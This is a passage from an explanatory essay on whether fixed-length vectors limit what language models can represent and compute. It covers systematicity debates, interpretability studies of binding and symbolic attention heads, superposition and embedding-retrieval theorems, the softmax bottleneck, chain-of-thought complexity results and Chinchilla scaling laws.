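where ⊗ is the tensor product. The dot product of a role with itself is 1, and with the other role it is 0.

Writing each grid's rows one after the other gives an ordinary vector of four numbers. The cosine between the two sentences' vectors is 0.67, so they are similar, as sentences about the same dog and man should be, but no longer identical. The code also tolerates some error. If the two role vectors overlapped slightly, with a dot product of 0.1, reading out the biter would give (1.3, 2.1), still much closer to "dog" than to "man".

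With only two roles, looking up who loves or hates in the sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally would return the sum of John and Bill. Multiplying each clause's grid by a vector for that clause's place in the sentence keeps the clauses separate without requiring a new feature for each sentence. But with word vectors of 300 entries and ten roles, a clause takes 3,000 numbers, and each further level of nesting multiplies that by ten, so capacity becomes a serious question.

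Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to schemes of this kind, writing that giving features a combinatorial structure would be "to give up the game", because the network would then be running a symbol system. But they also said that "of course" one can reconcile networks with symbol systems by using a network to implement a Turing machine. If a network can implement a symbol system, their argument doesn't set a limit in principle on what vectors can represent, which makes it much weaker as an argument against scaling.

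Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds are always systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences, which say that *a* or *b* stands in some relation to *a* or *b*. A network could store the four sentences as a list and use them perfectly, but the list would not explain why no speaker knows only three of them. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that Smolensky's scheme can explain it, but only with considerable ingenuity and strong constraints on the network's design. They also report behavioural failures in a transformer that other researchers had trained specifically to be systematic.

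Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed this with a Turing machine whose alphabet consists of names and verbs such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Having these symbols does not guarantee that the machine can also write the rearranged sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas agree that one can design a symbol system in which *a* may introduce *b* to *c* but *b* may not introduce anyone. However, they argue that the designer has to add a special restriction to get this, because symbol systems are systematic by default. This dispute matters less for forecasting language models than for psychology, because developers need a systematic model but don't need to prove that it had to be systematic.

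### Would training find such a code?

Smolensky's scheme shows that a vector code for structured thoughts exists, but not that training a network would produce it. A person chose the role vectors and specified the multiplication, whereas training starts from random numbers and adjusts them to reduce prediction errors, and there may be many other ways to do that.

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse (2023) used Jerry Fodor's ideas to argue against the view that scaling up language models will lead to general intelligence. Skalse aimed to collect the best arguments for doubt, without endorsing them all. A system that plans and reasons needs some way to represent facts, including new ones, such as that Alexander the Great never visited a McDonald's. If it can represent a blue block on a red block, it must also be able to represent a red block on a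 blue one. According to the argument, only a format with parts and rules for combining them can do both, and neural networks do not use such a format, so they should eventually reach a limit. Skalse found this fairly persuasive but was suspicious of it because the conclusion is so strong.

Skalse supports the argument with a network trained to copy binary numbers. Suppose we train it only on odd numbers, which all end in 1. The network can get every example right by always putting a 1 in the last place, so if it then receives 6 (110), it may well return 7 (111). A person who saw the same examples would guess that the task is to copy. The network could represent copying with the right connections, but each output unit has its own connections, so learning to copy the first digit does not help it copy the last. Skalse calls this memorisation, and concludes that being able to express a function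 is not the same as being able to understand it.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the same argument would count against brains. Neuron firing strengths do not look any more discrete or combinatorial than the multiplications inside a neural network, yet people reason. Anyone who uses the argument against artificial networks therefore has to say what brains have that these networks lack. Another commenter pointed out that digital computers implement discrete symbols with continuous electric currents.

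Skalse answered that brains and artificial networks could differ in how their connections form. A brain does not start as a blank slate. Evolution may have built some language-like format into people, while gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, may be unlikely to produce one. Because this is possible, Shah's comparison does not refute the argument. But Skalse gave no evidence that gradient descent fails to produce such a format, and the original argument only assumed that it does.

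Shah's other reply was that the training data would force a network to develop such representations. Text on the internet includes people doing sums, drawing conclusions and testing hypotheses, and Shah thought that predicting it very well might require representations that support the same kinds of reasoning. Skalse doubted that good prediction required this. Computers beat the best chess players by searching through possible moves, without the human-like strategic concepts that many people had thought necessary. Similarly, an enormous collection of shallow rules of thumb might predict text well without reasoning.

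The most important part of Skalse's answer is that a format with parts and rules is useful because it lets a system go from a few examples to cases it has never seen. If a network acquires the format only after seeing examples of every case we want it to handle, that benefit is lost, however good its predictions are. Shah objected that models might just as well generalise better than they seem to. Neither could settle this from first principles, because it depends on which solution training finds among the many that fit the data.

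### What researchers find inside trained models

To answer a question about the text "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall", a model has to match each quality to the right person, which researchers call binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models do this with markers called binding IDs. The model adds the same marker to its vectors for "Alice" and "friendly" and a different marker to its vectors for "Bob" and "tall". When asked about Bob, it retrieves the quality with Bob's marker. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the model's stored vectors for the two qualities, it still matched each quality to the right person, so the matching did not depend on those positions.

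This scheme is simpler than Smolensky's because it adds markers instead of multiplying by them. Addition would fail if the model had to add up the whole sentence into a single vector, since "dog" plus marker 1 plus "man" plus marker 2 equals "man" plus marker 1 plus "dog" plus marker 2. It works in a transformer because each token keeps its own vector. The objection that sums of word vectors lose track of who did what therefore applies to a single summed vector for a whole sentence, but not to a transformer's hidden states.

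*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) examines what the markers contain. In a text that says which boxes hold the coffee, the stone and the map, part of each vector encodes whether an item came first, second or third. Altering that part changes which item the model retrieves. These models therefore seem to bind items by something like their number in a list. This is simpler than a grammatical role such as biter, but it also keeps the pairs apart.

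Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to algebraic variables. They showed models groups of three random tokens that follow one of two patterns. In ABA the last token repeats the first, as in "iac ilege iac", and in ABB it repeats the second. After two complete groups, the model sees the first two tokens of a third group and must supply the last. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on associations between them in the training text. Llama-3.1 70B answered 95% of these problems correctly.

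Yang and colleagues found that the model solves the task in three stages, each carried out by different attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within each layer). Heads in the early layers compare the tokens in each complete group and label the last one A or B, depending on which earlier token it repeats. Heads in the middle layers use these labels to predict the next letter. Heads in the later layers then find the token that has this letter in the unfinished group and output it. The model can thus work with "A" regardless of which token it stands for.

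The evidence comes from changing the model as it runs. Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of texts in which a group of tokens ends with the same token but follows a different pattern, then copied a head's output from one text into the model's run on the other. For the heads they identified, this shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other pattern requires, so these heads carry more than the identity of the token, which is the same in both texts. When they switched off the heads with the largest effect, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads did this only when almost none were left. A simple classifier trained to tell the two patterns apart from the heads' outputs was over 98% accurate on tokens it had not been trained on.

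The match to a classical symbol system is imperfect because the heads' outputs are only partly abstract and also contain some information about the specific tokens. The same three stages appeared in analogies between strings of letters and between words, but the heads that mattered for word analogies overlapped little with those for the other tasks. Llama seems to have learned several similar mechanisms, which is less efficient than using one general rule.

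People are not perfect symbol systems either, because their reasoning depends on what a problem is about as well as on its logical form. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that neural networks trained to combine concepts match the variety in people's answers better than purely symbolic models do. It still finds a gap between networks and people in compositionality, but the gap is smaller than ever.

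Yang and colleagues think their results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the models seem to reason abstractly only by developing their own symbol processing. If so, reasoning does need structure, as the critics claimed, but vectors learned from text can have it.

### Does the machinery come with size?

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. The four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did badly on the task and showed no robust sign of the early heads. The other nine, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three kinds of head. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms may appear only at certain model sizes or amounts of training data. But Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model that succeeded, is not much bigger than the largest GPT-2, and Google trained it years later on far more text. Data is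 therefore a more likely explanation than the number of parameters.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested this by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. Their standard network had the same design as the smallest GPT-2. They added the average difference between the vectors for the two patterns to the network's vectors at a single token, then measured the "flip rate", which is how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. A high flip rate means the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens and uses it to answer.

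The flip rate was close to zero with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. It was zero with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500 or more. With the vocabulary kept at 100 tokens, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2 could therefore learn the first stage of the mechanism if its training data was varied enough. It did not develop the later stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama, and used a different method to apply the pattern.

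Li and Webb also trained a network without attention, which is much closer to the one in Skalse's copying example. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to learn the task. In a test similar to training only on odd numbers, they showed the network some tokens only in the A role and others only in the B role, then reversed these roles at test time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the network did worse the more tokens they restricted in this way. With 10,000 tokens it made no mistakes, even when every token had appeared in only one role. So a simple network can generalise beyond its data in the way that Skalse doubted, if that data is varied. Unlike Skalse's network, which had to learn about each digit separately, this one had the advantage of using the same vector for a token wherever the token appeared.

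More parameters did not help and may have delayed the mechanism. Li and Webb compared their standard network, with 86 million parameters, to one with about half a million, using a vocabulary of 50 tokens. The small network had a flip rate of 96% by the time it had learned the task. The large one learned the task sooner but had a flip rate of zero at that point, and developed the mechanism only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb's explanation is that only the large network had room for a statistical shortcut. Al-Saeedi and Härmä, in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), likewise found that a model with only two layers could learn abstract patterns. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that symbolic mechanisms are more closely tied to a model's development than to its number of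 parameters.

These results count against the premise that more text only gives a better fit to the same patterns. In Li and Webb's experiments, two networks could both solve the task on new examples while only one represented the pattern itself, and more varied data moved networks from one kind of solution to the other. Developers usually add text as well as parameters when they scale up a language model, so larger models may develop more of this machinery even if their size is not the cause. But Li and Webb used small networks and artificial tasks, and nobody has shown that ordinary text is varied enough for every kind of structure that reasoning needs.

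Skalse's concern about the amount of data also remains. In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern like ABA or ABB after about two minutes of listening, and used this to argue that people process symbols. Llama-3.1 needs only two examples, but it has already been trained on trillions of tokens, and repetition is one of the most common patterns in text. Structures that rarely occur in text would be a harder test.

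## How much can a vector of fixed length represent?

A code for structured thoughts is useful only if it fits into a model's vectors. Smolensky's tensor products quickly outgrow the few thousand entries in each hidden state of even a large language model. Unlike the worries about grounding and structure, the worry that vectors are too short leads to exact theorems. According to most of them, the length a vector needs depends mainly on how many things it has to represent at the same time. It grows only with the logarithm of the number of different things the vector might have to represent.

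### More directions than dimensions

A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. If a model gave each feature of a text, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, its own perpendicular direction, it could read off any feature with a dot product, without interference from the others. But a model of width 4,096 could represent only 4,096 features this way, too few even to give each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary its own direction.

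The directions do not have to be exactly perpendicular, however. In a plane, three arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart have dot products of −0.5 with one another, which is a large overlap. Overlaps are usually much smaller in high-dimensional spaces, where two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√*m* in size, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. A standard calculation with random vectors shows that at least *e*^(*m*ε²/4) directions fit into the space with all their overlaps below ε. For 4,096 dimensions, this gives about 28,000 directions with overlaps below 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps below 0.2.

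Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that neural networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. They called this superposition. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the idea goes back to studies of word embeddings from 2016 and 2018. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends it to features that need several dimensions each.

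*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) examined four families of open language models and found that they represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features' vectors overlap, and that this overlap shrinks as width increases. A network could instead avoid overlap by keeping only the most common features and making their vectors perpendicular.

Some overlap is unavoidable. If a space of *m* dimensions contains *v* vectors of length 1, and *v* is greater than *m*, then the largest overlap between any two of them is at least

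√( (*v* − *m*) / (*m*(*v* − 1)) ).

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short derivation. The dot products of all pairs of vectors form a table with *v* rows and *v* columns. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, so the diagonal adds up to *v*. The table's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it stretches space in each of its main directions, also add up to *v*, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries. Because the vectors have only *m* dimensions, at most *m* eigenvalues are nonzero. A fixed total has the smallest sum of squares when all its parts are equal, so the squares add up to at least *v*²/*m*. The diagonal accounts for *v* of this, which leaves at least *v*²/*m* − *v* for the other *v*(*v* − 1) entries. Their average square is therefore at least (*v* − *m*) / (*m*(*v* − 1)), and the largest of them, ignoring sign, is at least the square root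 of that.

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is √(45,904 / (4,096 × 49,999)), or about 0.015. A typical pair of random directions overlaps by 0.016, already close to the best possible average. Adding features barely raises the bound, which approaches 1/√*m* = 0.0156 as their number grows. But the bound is only a minimum for the worst pair's overlap. Liu and colleagues point out that at most *m*(*m* + 1)/2 vectors, about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, can meet it exactly.

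An overlap of 0.015 is harmless on its own, but overlaps add up when many features are present at once. Suppose a model has 50,000 features in random directions, each either absent (0) or present (1), and a simple readout counts a feature as present if its dot product with the hidden state is above 0.5. Each present feature adds a small random amount to the dot product for every other feature, so *s* present features create noise with a typical size of √(*s*/4,096). With 40 features present, the noise is about 0.1 and the readout wrongly detects a feature about once in every hundred hidden states. With 100, the noise is about 0.16 and it wrongly detects about 34 features in each hidden state. With 4,096, the noise is as large as the signal.

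Some methods of reading a vector can recover more features than others, so a vector's capacity depends partly on the method used. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) defines the "packing degree" of a code as the number of usable features per dimension, for a given reading method and error tolerance. In one of its examples, the packing degree is 2 if any method is allowed, but 0 if the method can only take dot products and must keep its error below one half.

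### Finding documents with a single vector

Modern search systems often compute one embedding, or vector, for each document in advance. They then compute a vector for each query and return the *k* documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) asks whether such a system can return every possible set of *k* documents. For example, a collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs. To be able to return all of them, the system needs a query vector for each pair that ranks those two documents first.

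Their theorem assumes that all vectors have length 1, and that each wanted document scores at least 2γ higher than each unwanted one. The number γ is the margin, which protects the result against noise and rounding. The proof has three steps:

1. Take two different sets of *k* documents, *S* and *T*. Some document *i* belongs only to *S*, and some document *j* belongs only to *T*. The query vector for *S* scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the query vector for *T* scores *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Since the vectors for *i* and *j* are at most 2 apart, the two scores can differ this much only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
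2. Now draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ.
3. In *d* dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power *d*. The large ball therefore has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^*d* small ones.

Each set of *k* documents needs its own small ball. If C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*, it follows that

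*d* ≥ log C(*n*, *k*) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For pairs from a million documents, C(*n*, *k*) is about 5 × 10¹¹, and its natural logarithm is 26.9. With a margin of 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or 2.4, so the system needs at least 12 dimensions. For sets of ten documents it needs at least 52. Both numbers are small compared with the dimensions of embeddings in research systems, which go up to about 4,096. For sets of 1,000 documents the formula gives 3,296, but Weller and colleagues note that web search mostly uses fewer than 1,000.

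Weller and colleagues suspected that the real requirement was much higher than this minimum, so they ran an experiment without any text. They gave every document and query its own vector and adjusted the vectors directly until each query ranked its pair of documents first. A real system couldn't do this because it wouldn't know the right answers in advance. They then added documents until the procedure failed. It could handle about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 99 with 18, and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted these results closely, and extending it gave limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They concluded that even the longest embeddings in use are too short for web search.

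They also built a test in plain English, called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what a made-up person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each query has exactly two right answers. All the right answers come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents. The table gives the percentage of right answers each method found among its top results.

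| Method | How it represents a document | 50,000 documents, top 100 | 46 documents, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, the best single-vector model | one vector of 4,096 numbers | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | weighted word counts | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reads all the documents with the queries | not tested | 100 |

The other single-vector models scored between 3.3 and 12.9 on the large version, although the task would be easy for a person with a search box. BM25, a method from the 1990s, does well because it matches exact words, in effect using vectors with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. When Weller and colleagues replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

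Most of the models scored higher with longer embeddings, which fits the idea that length is the bottleneck, but other results do not fit it. In the experiment without text, 12 dimensions were enough for all the pairs from 46 documents, yet models with up to 4,096 dimensions failed on the 46-document version of the test. Weller and colleagues also trained a model on similar queries, which hardly helped, and then on the test queries themselves, which let it solve the test almost perfectly. The model's vectors were therefore long enough to hold the right arrangement, but the model did not learn that arrangement from similar queries.

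### Is length the real obstacle?

Search systems work well in practice with vectors of about 1,000 dimensions and millions or billions of documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) set out to explain this in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* Weller and colleagues had proved that too few dimensions make a given margin impossible, but had not shown how many dimensions are enough.

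If the right documents only have to outscore the others, by however small a margin, very few dimensions are needed. When each query has one right document, two dimensions are enough for any number of documents. The documents can be placed around a circle, and a query vector that points straight at one of them ranks it first. But with a million documents evenly spaced, the next-best document scores only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ less, so a tiny error can change the result. When each query has *k* right documents, 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough, but the ranking is similarly fragile.

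Bangachev and colleagues proved that the largest possible margin for all sets of *k* documents is about 1/(2√*k*), however many dimensions there are. They also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is both necessary and sufficient to get close to that margin. To prove that this many dimensions is sufficient, they start with ideal vectors in a very large space and project them at random into a smaller one. A random projection nearly preserves the lengths of a limited number of vectors, and they show that preserving a limited number of combinations of the document vectors is enough to keep every query's margin.

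The size of the collection therefore affects the number of dimensions needed only through log *n*, which is only one and a half times as large for a billion documents as for a million. The size of the answer matters much more, because a set of 1,000 documents needs roughly a hundred times as many dimensions as a set of ten.

This result also undermines some of Weller and colleagues' figures, which all assume a margin of 0.1. The best possible margin is about 0.05 for sets of 100 documents and 0.016 for sets of 1,000, so their figures for sets of these sizes describe a task that is impossible with vectors of any length. With a margin of 0.016, their formula gives at least 1,900 dimensions, not 3,296, for sets of 1,000 from a million documents. That is still more than most web search systems use.

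The cubic curve reflected a weakness of one training method, so its forecast for web search does not follow from the geometry. Weller and colleagues had adjusted their vectors with InfoNCE, a standard training formula that makes the right documents compete against all the others. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid formula, which judges each pairing of a query and a document separately. They needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Both experiments used free vectors, though, so neither shows how many dimensions a model needs when it has to compute its vectors from text.

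Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, studied that case on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors from real models fixed and used the known right answers to search for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly every dataset, these query vectors could find more than 95% of the right documents, even with a small model of 768 dimensions. The exception was a dataset whose queries have a median of 529 right answers, where one would expect vector length to matter. Models that computed the query vector from the query's text rarely found more than half of the right documents, and often less than a quarter, even after further training. On LIMIT, one of these models found all the right answers for the queries it had trained on but only 6.8% for new ones, while a model with one vector per token found 99.8% for new queries.

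Because this test chooses each query vector with the answer already known, a score of 95% shows only that a suitable point exists in the space. A model has to find that point from the words of the query, and Wikum and colleagues prove that learning to do this can be very hard. They constructed an artificial task in which changing one keyword, such as "insulated" to "lightweight", can completely change the set of right documents. A small network could compute the perfect query vectors for this task, but any learner that relies on averages over the training data, as ordinary training roughly does, would need an exponential number of steps to beat guessing. The result covers only this task and does not show that ordinary queries are equally hard.

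*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) argues that using one vector per token would still help even if a single vector could be as long as all of them together, and notes that Weller and colleagues had left this question open. This matters for language models, which also keep one vector per token.

### The last step of a language model

The last step in a language model's prediction resembles a search. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. One hidden state therefore has to produce tens of thousands of probabilities.

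A toy model shows why a fixed width restricts what a language model can predict. Suppose the width is 1, so the hidden state is a single number, and the vocabulary has three words with the vectors −2, −0.5 and 3. A hidden state of 1 gives the third word a probability of 96%, and a hidden state of −1 gives the first word a probability of 81%. No hidden state can make the second word the most likely, because −0.5 lies between the other two numbers. The earlier layers can't change this, no matter how powerful they are.

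In 2018, Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this restriction the softmax bottleneck. A model that had to produce every possible set of probabilities would need a width about as large as its vocabulary. They proposed computing several sets of probabilities from each context and averaging them, because the average can be a set of probabilities that a single softmax cannot produce. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) applied the same method to models that predict missing facts in large databases. It improved predictions on large, dense databases and needed far fewer extra parameters than making the vectors longer.

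But a language model does not need to produce every possible set of probabilities. After "the cat sat on the", only a few words, such as "mat", "floor" and "couch", are plausible. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, asked how wide a model has to be to split probability evenly among any *k* tokens and give all others zero.

The analogy between capitals and countries from the previous section shows how this can go wrong. If "London" − "UK" + "France" were exactly equal to "Paris", then "London" + "France" would equal "Paris" + "UK". For any hidden state, the scores of "London" and "France" would then have the same sum as the scores of "Paris" and "UK". Suppose a text says that a card has either "London" or "France" written on it, and the model should give each word a probability of 50%. "London" and "France" must tie for the highest score.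 Since the scores of "Paris" and "UK" have the same sum and neither can be higher, both must equal that score too, so the model gives all four words the same probability.

Geometrically, the four words are the corners of a parallelogram, and the line from "London" to "France" crosses the line from "Paris" to "UK". Johann Radon proved that any *m* + 2 points in *m* dimensions can be divided into two groups that cross in this sense. Zucchet and colleagues used this theorem to prove that a model can choose evenly within every possible set of *k* tokens only if its width is at least 2*k*.

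They also proved that 2*k* dimensions are enough. Each token gets its own number *t*, and its vector is (*t*, *t*², …, *t*²ᵏ). If the entries of a hidden state are the coefficients of a polynomial, a token's score is the polynomial's value at that token's *t*. For example, the polynomial −(*t* − *a*)²(*t* − *b*)² is zero at *a* and *b* and negative everywhere else, so the tokens at *a* and *b* tie for first place. The vectors leave out the polynomial's constant term, but it is the same for every token, so softmax ignores it. Each extra token in the set adds two powers of *t*, and so two dimensions.

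By this result, a model of width 4,096 could choose evenly among any 2,048 tokens. The proof makes several idealising assumptions:

- The layers before the last can produce exactly the right hidden state for every context.
- The designer can choose the vectors for the tokens freely, and training plays no part.
- The right answer is always a perfectly even choice among *k* tokens, and the model must be able to handle every possible set of *k*.
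- The model can multiply its scores by an arbitrarily large number, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

The first two assumptions make the task easier than it is for a real model, so 2*k* is a minimum. Zucchet and colleagues show that when the hidden states can be slightly wrong, a width proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*) is enough to approximate the right probabilities, where *d* is the vocabulary size. The retrieval result has the same form because both problems are versions of recovering a few active items from a short list of measurements.

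The third assumption makes the task harder than it is in practice. Thousands of tokens can be about equally likely in some contexts, such as before a random surname, but those tokens usually have something in common. A model can give all surnames a shared direction, and it rarely needs to assign equal probabilities to 2,000 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary.

Width did make a difference in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. They trained small transformers on artificial text in which the previous two words determine the probabilities of the next. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the models did worse where more words could follow, and they gave too much probability to words that could not follow. Greater width helped a lot in these ambiguous contexts and hardly at all where only one word could follow. They looked for the same effect in ordinary text by comparing OLMo-2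 1B, an open model, with the larger OLMo-2 13B, which stood in for the true probabilities. The two models' predictions differed more in ambiguous contexts. Some rare contexts were exceptions because the models could copy the next word from earlier in the text.

Zucchet and colleagues call this the curse of ambiguity, and width is only one of its causes. An ambiguous context also takes up more of a model's parameters and training steps, and each training example contains only one of the words that could have followed. They expect scale to reduce the problem but not remove it.

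This is evidence of a limit, but the limit affects reasoning less than one might expect. A surname or a story can continue in many ways, whereas a step in a calculation often has only one right continuation. For *k* = 1, the theorem requires a width of 2.

### From one vector to a whole model

The theorems on retrieval and on ambiguity apply to a single vector used in a dot product. A transformer instead keeps a vector for every token. At a width of 4,096, a text of 1,000 tokens gives it about 4 million numbers per layer, and attention can draw on any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer every query on the small version of LIMIT because it did not have to compress each document into one vector before receiving the question.

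Badreddine and colleagues explain that a narrow layer in the middle of a network usually does little harm because later layers can reshape its output, whereas no layer comes after the last one to correct its output.

The last hidden state must contain enough information to choose the next token, but the model computes a new hidden state for each token. A model can therefore name 1,000 documents one after another, with each hidden state picking out only one, whereas a search system needs a single vector that picks out the whole set. The model must still keep track of the documents it has already named, which it can do by looking back at its own text.

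Writing things down also helps with a different limit, the number of layers. Each layer can use the results of the one before, so a model with 80 layers has at most 80 successive stages of computation before it produces a token. Many problems need more stages than that. Suppose someone swaps two of five cups 1,000 times and asks where each cup ended up. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one at a time. A model could shorten this by working out the effect of each pair of swaps in parallel, then combining the pairs, and so on. Even so, the number of stages grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

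Complexity theorists have made this precise. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, answering at once, can solve only problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. These circuits also have a fixed number of layers, but they can be very wide. Most theorists believe, based on an unproved conjecture, that such circuits cannot follow the cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps. This is one of the limits in principle that Millière and Buckner mention. A wider vector would not remove it, because it comes from the number of layers.

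The limit changes if the model can write intermediate steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that the gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. If it grows only logarithmically, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve every problem that a machine with fixed memory can solve by reading the input once, including the one with the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers with a small change to the standard design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, the class known as P.

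In the same year, Guhao Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for arithmetic. Assuming the same conjecture, if a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to evaluate an arithmetic expression without writing out intermediate steps, the number of parameters it needs grows faster than any power of the expression's length. A transformer of constant size can evaluate such expressions if it writes out the steps.

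Suppose a model with 80 layers writes 1,000 tokens before it answers. It can then compute in up to 80,000 successive steps, because each new token builds on the results of the previous ones. Only the chosen token passes from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next, and a token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits. But the model can spread a result over as many tokens as it needs, and attention can still use the vectors from all earlier positions.

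So a limit on what one vector can hold does not apply to what a model can work out if the model is allowed to write text. Real models still face practical limits, since they have a maximum text length and writing takes time and money.

The more serious reservation is that these proofs, like the one about width, show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. In Barman and colleagues' test, for example, Qwen3-32B failed most of the longest additions even when given the rule explicitly. Errors also build up over many steps unless the model can notice and correct them. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

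## Do scaling laws show a floor set by the vectors?

The theorems about vector length describe what the best possible parameters could do, whereas scaling laws describe trained models and so can show whether real models run into a limit. If vectors left an error that no amount of scaling could remove, the loss would level off above that of a perfect predictor. The loss in the standard formula does level off, but it is hard to tell how much of that floor, if any, comes from the vectors.

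### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When there was plenty of text, the loss closely followed

*L*(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076,

where *L* is the loss in nats per token and *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out the token embeddings. This is a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage. Doubling *N* cuts the loss by about 5% at any size, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula has no floor, so a model that kept growing would eventually predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not happen and wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss",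 but their largest models showed no sign of it.

Two years later at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula that does have a floor:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The term *A*/*N*^α is the error due to limited model size. *A* sets the scale of this error, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. Likewise, *B*/*D*^β is the error due to limited training text. *E*, called the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain if model size and training text were both infinite.

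Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as the Chinchilla scaling law. They tested it with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher, which took the same amount of computation to train but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text.

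The published paper rounded the fitted constants, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study by the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered more exact values from the paper's source files:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.6934 + 406.4/*N*^0.3392 + 410.7/*D*^0.2849.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.085 and the text term is 0.142, which gives a loss of 1.92. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the terms fall to 0.039 and 0.074, and the loss falls to 1.81. Computation is roughly 6*ND*, so this 6% reduction in loss takes 100 times as much computation. Perplexity falls from 6.8 to 6.1, and the lowest value the formula allows is 5.4.

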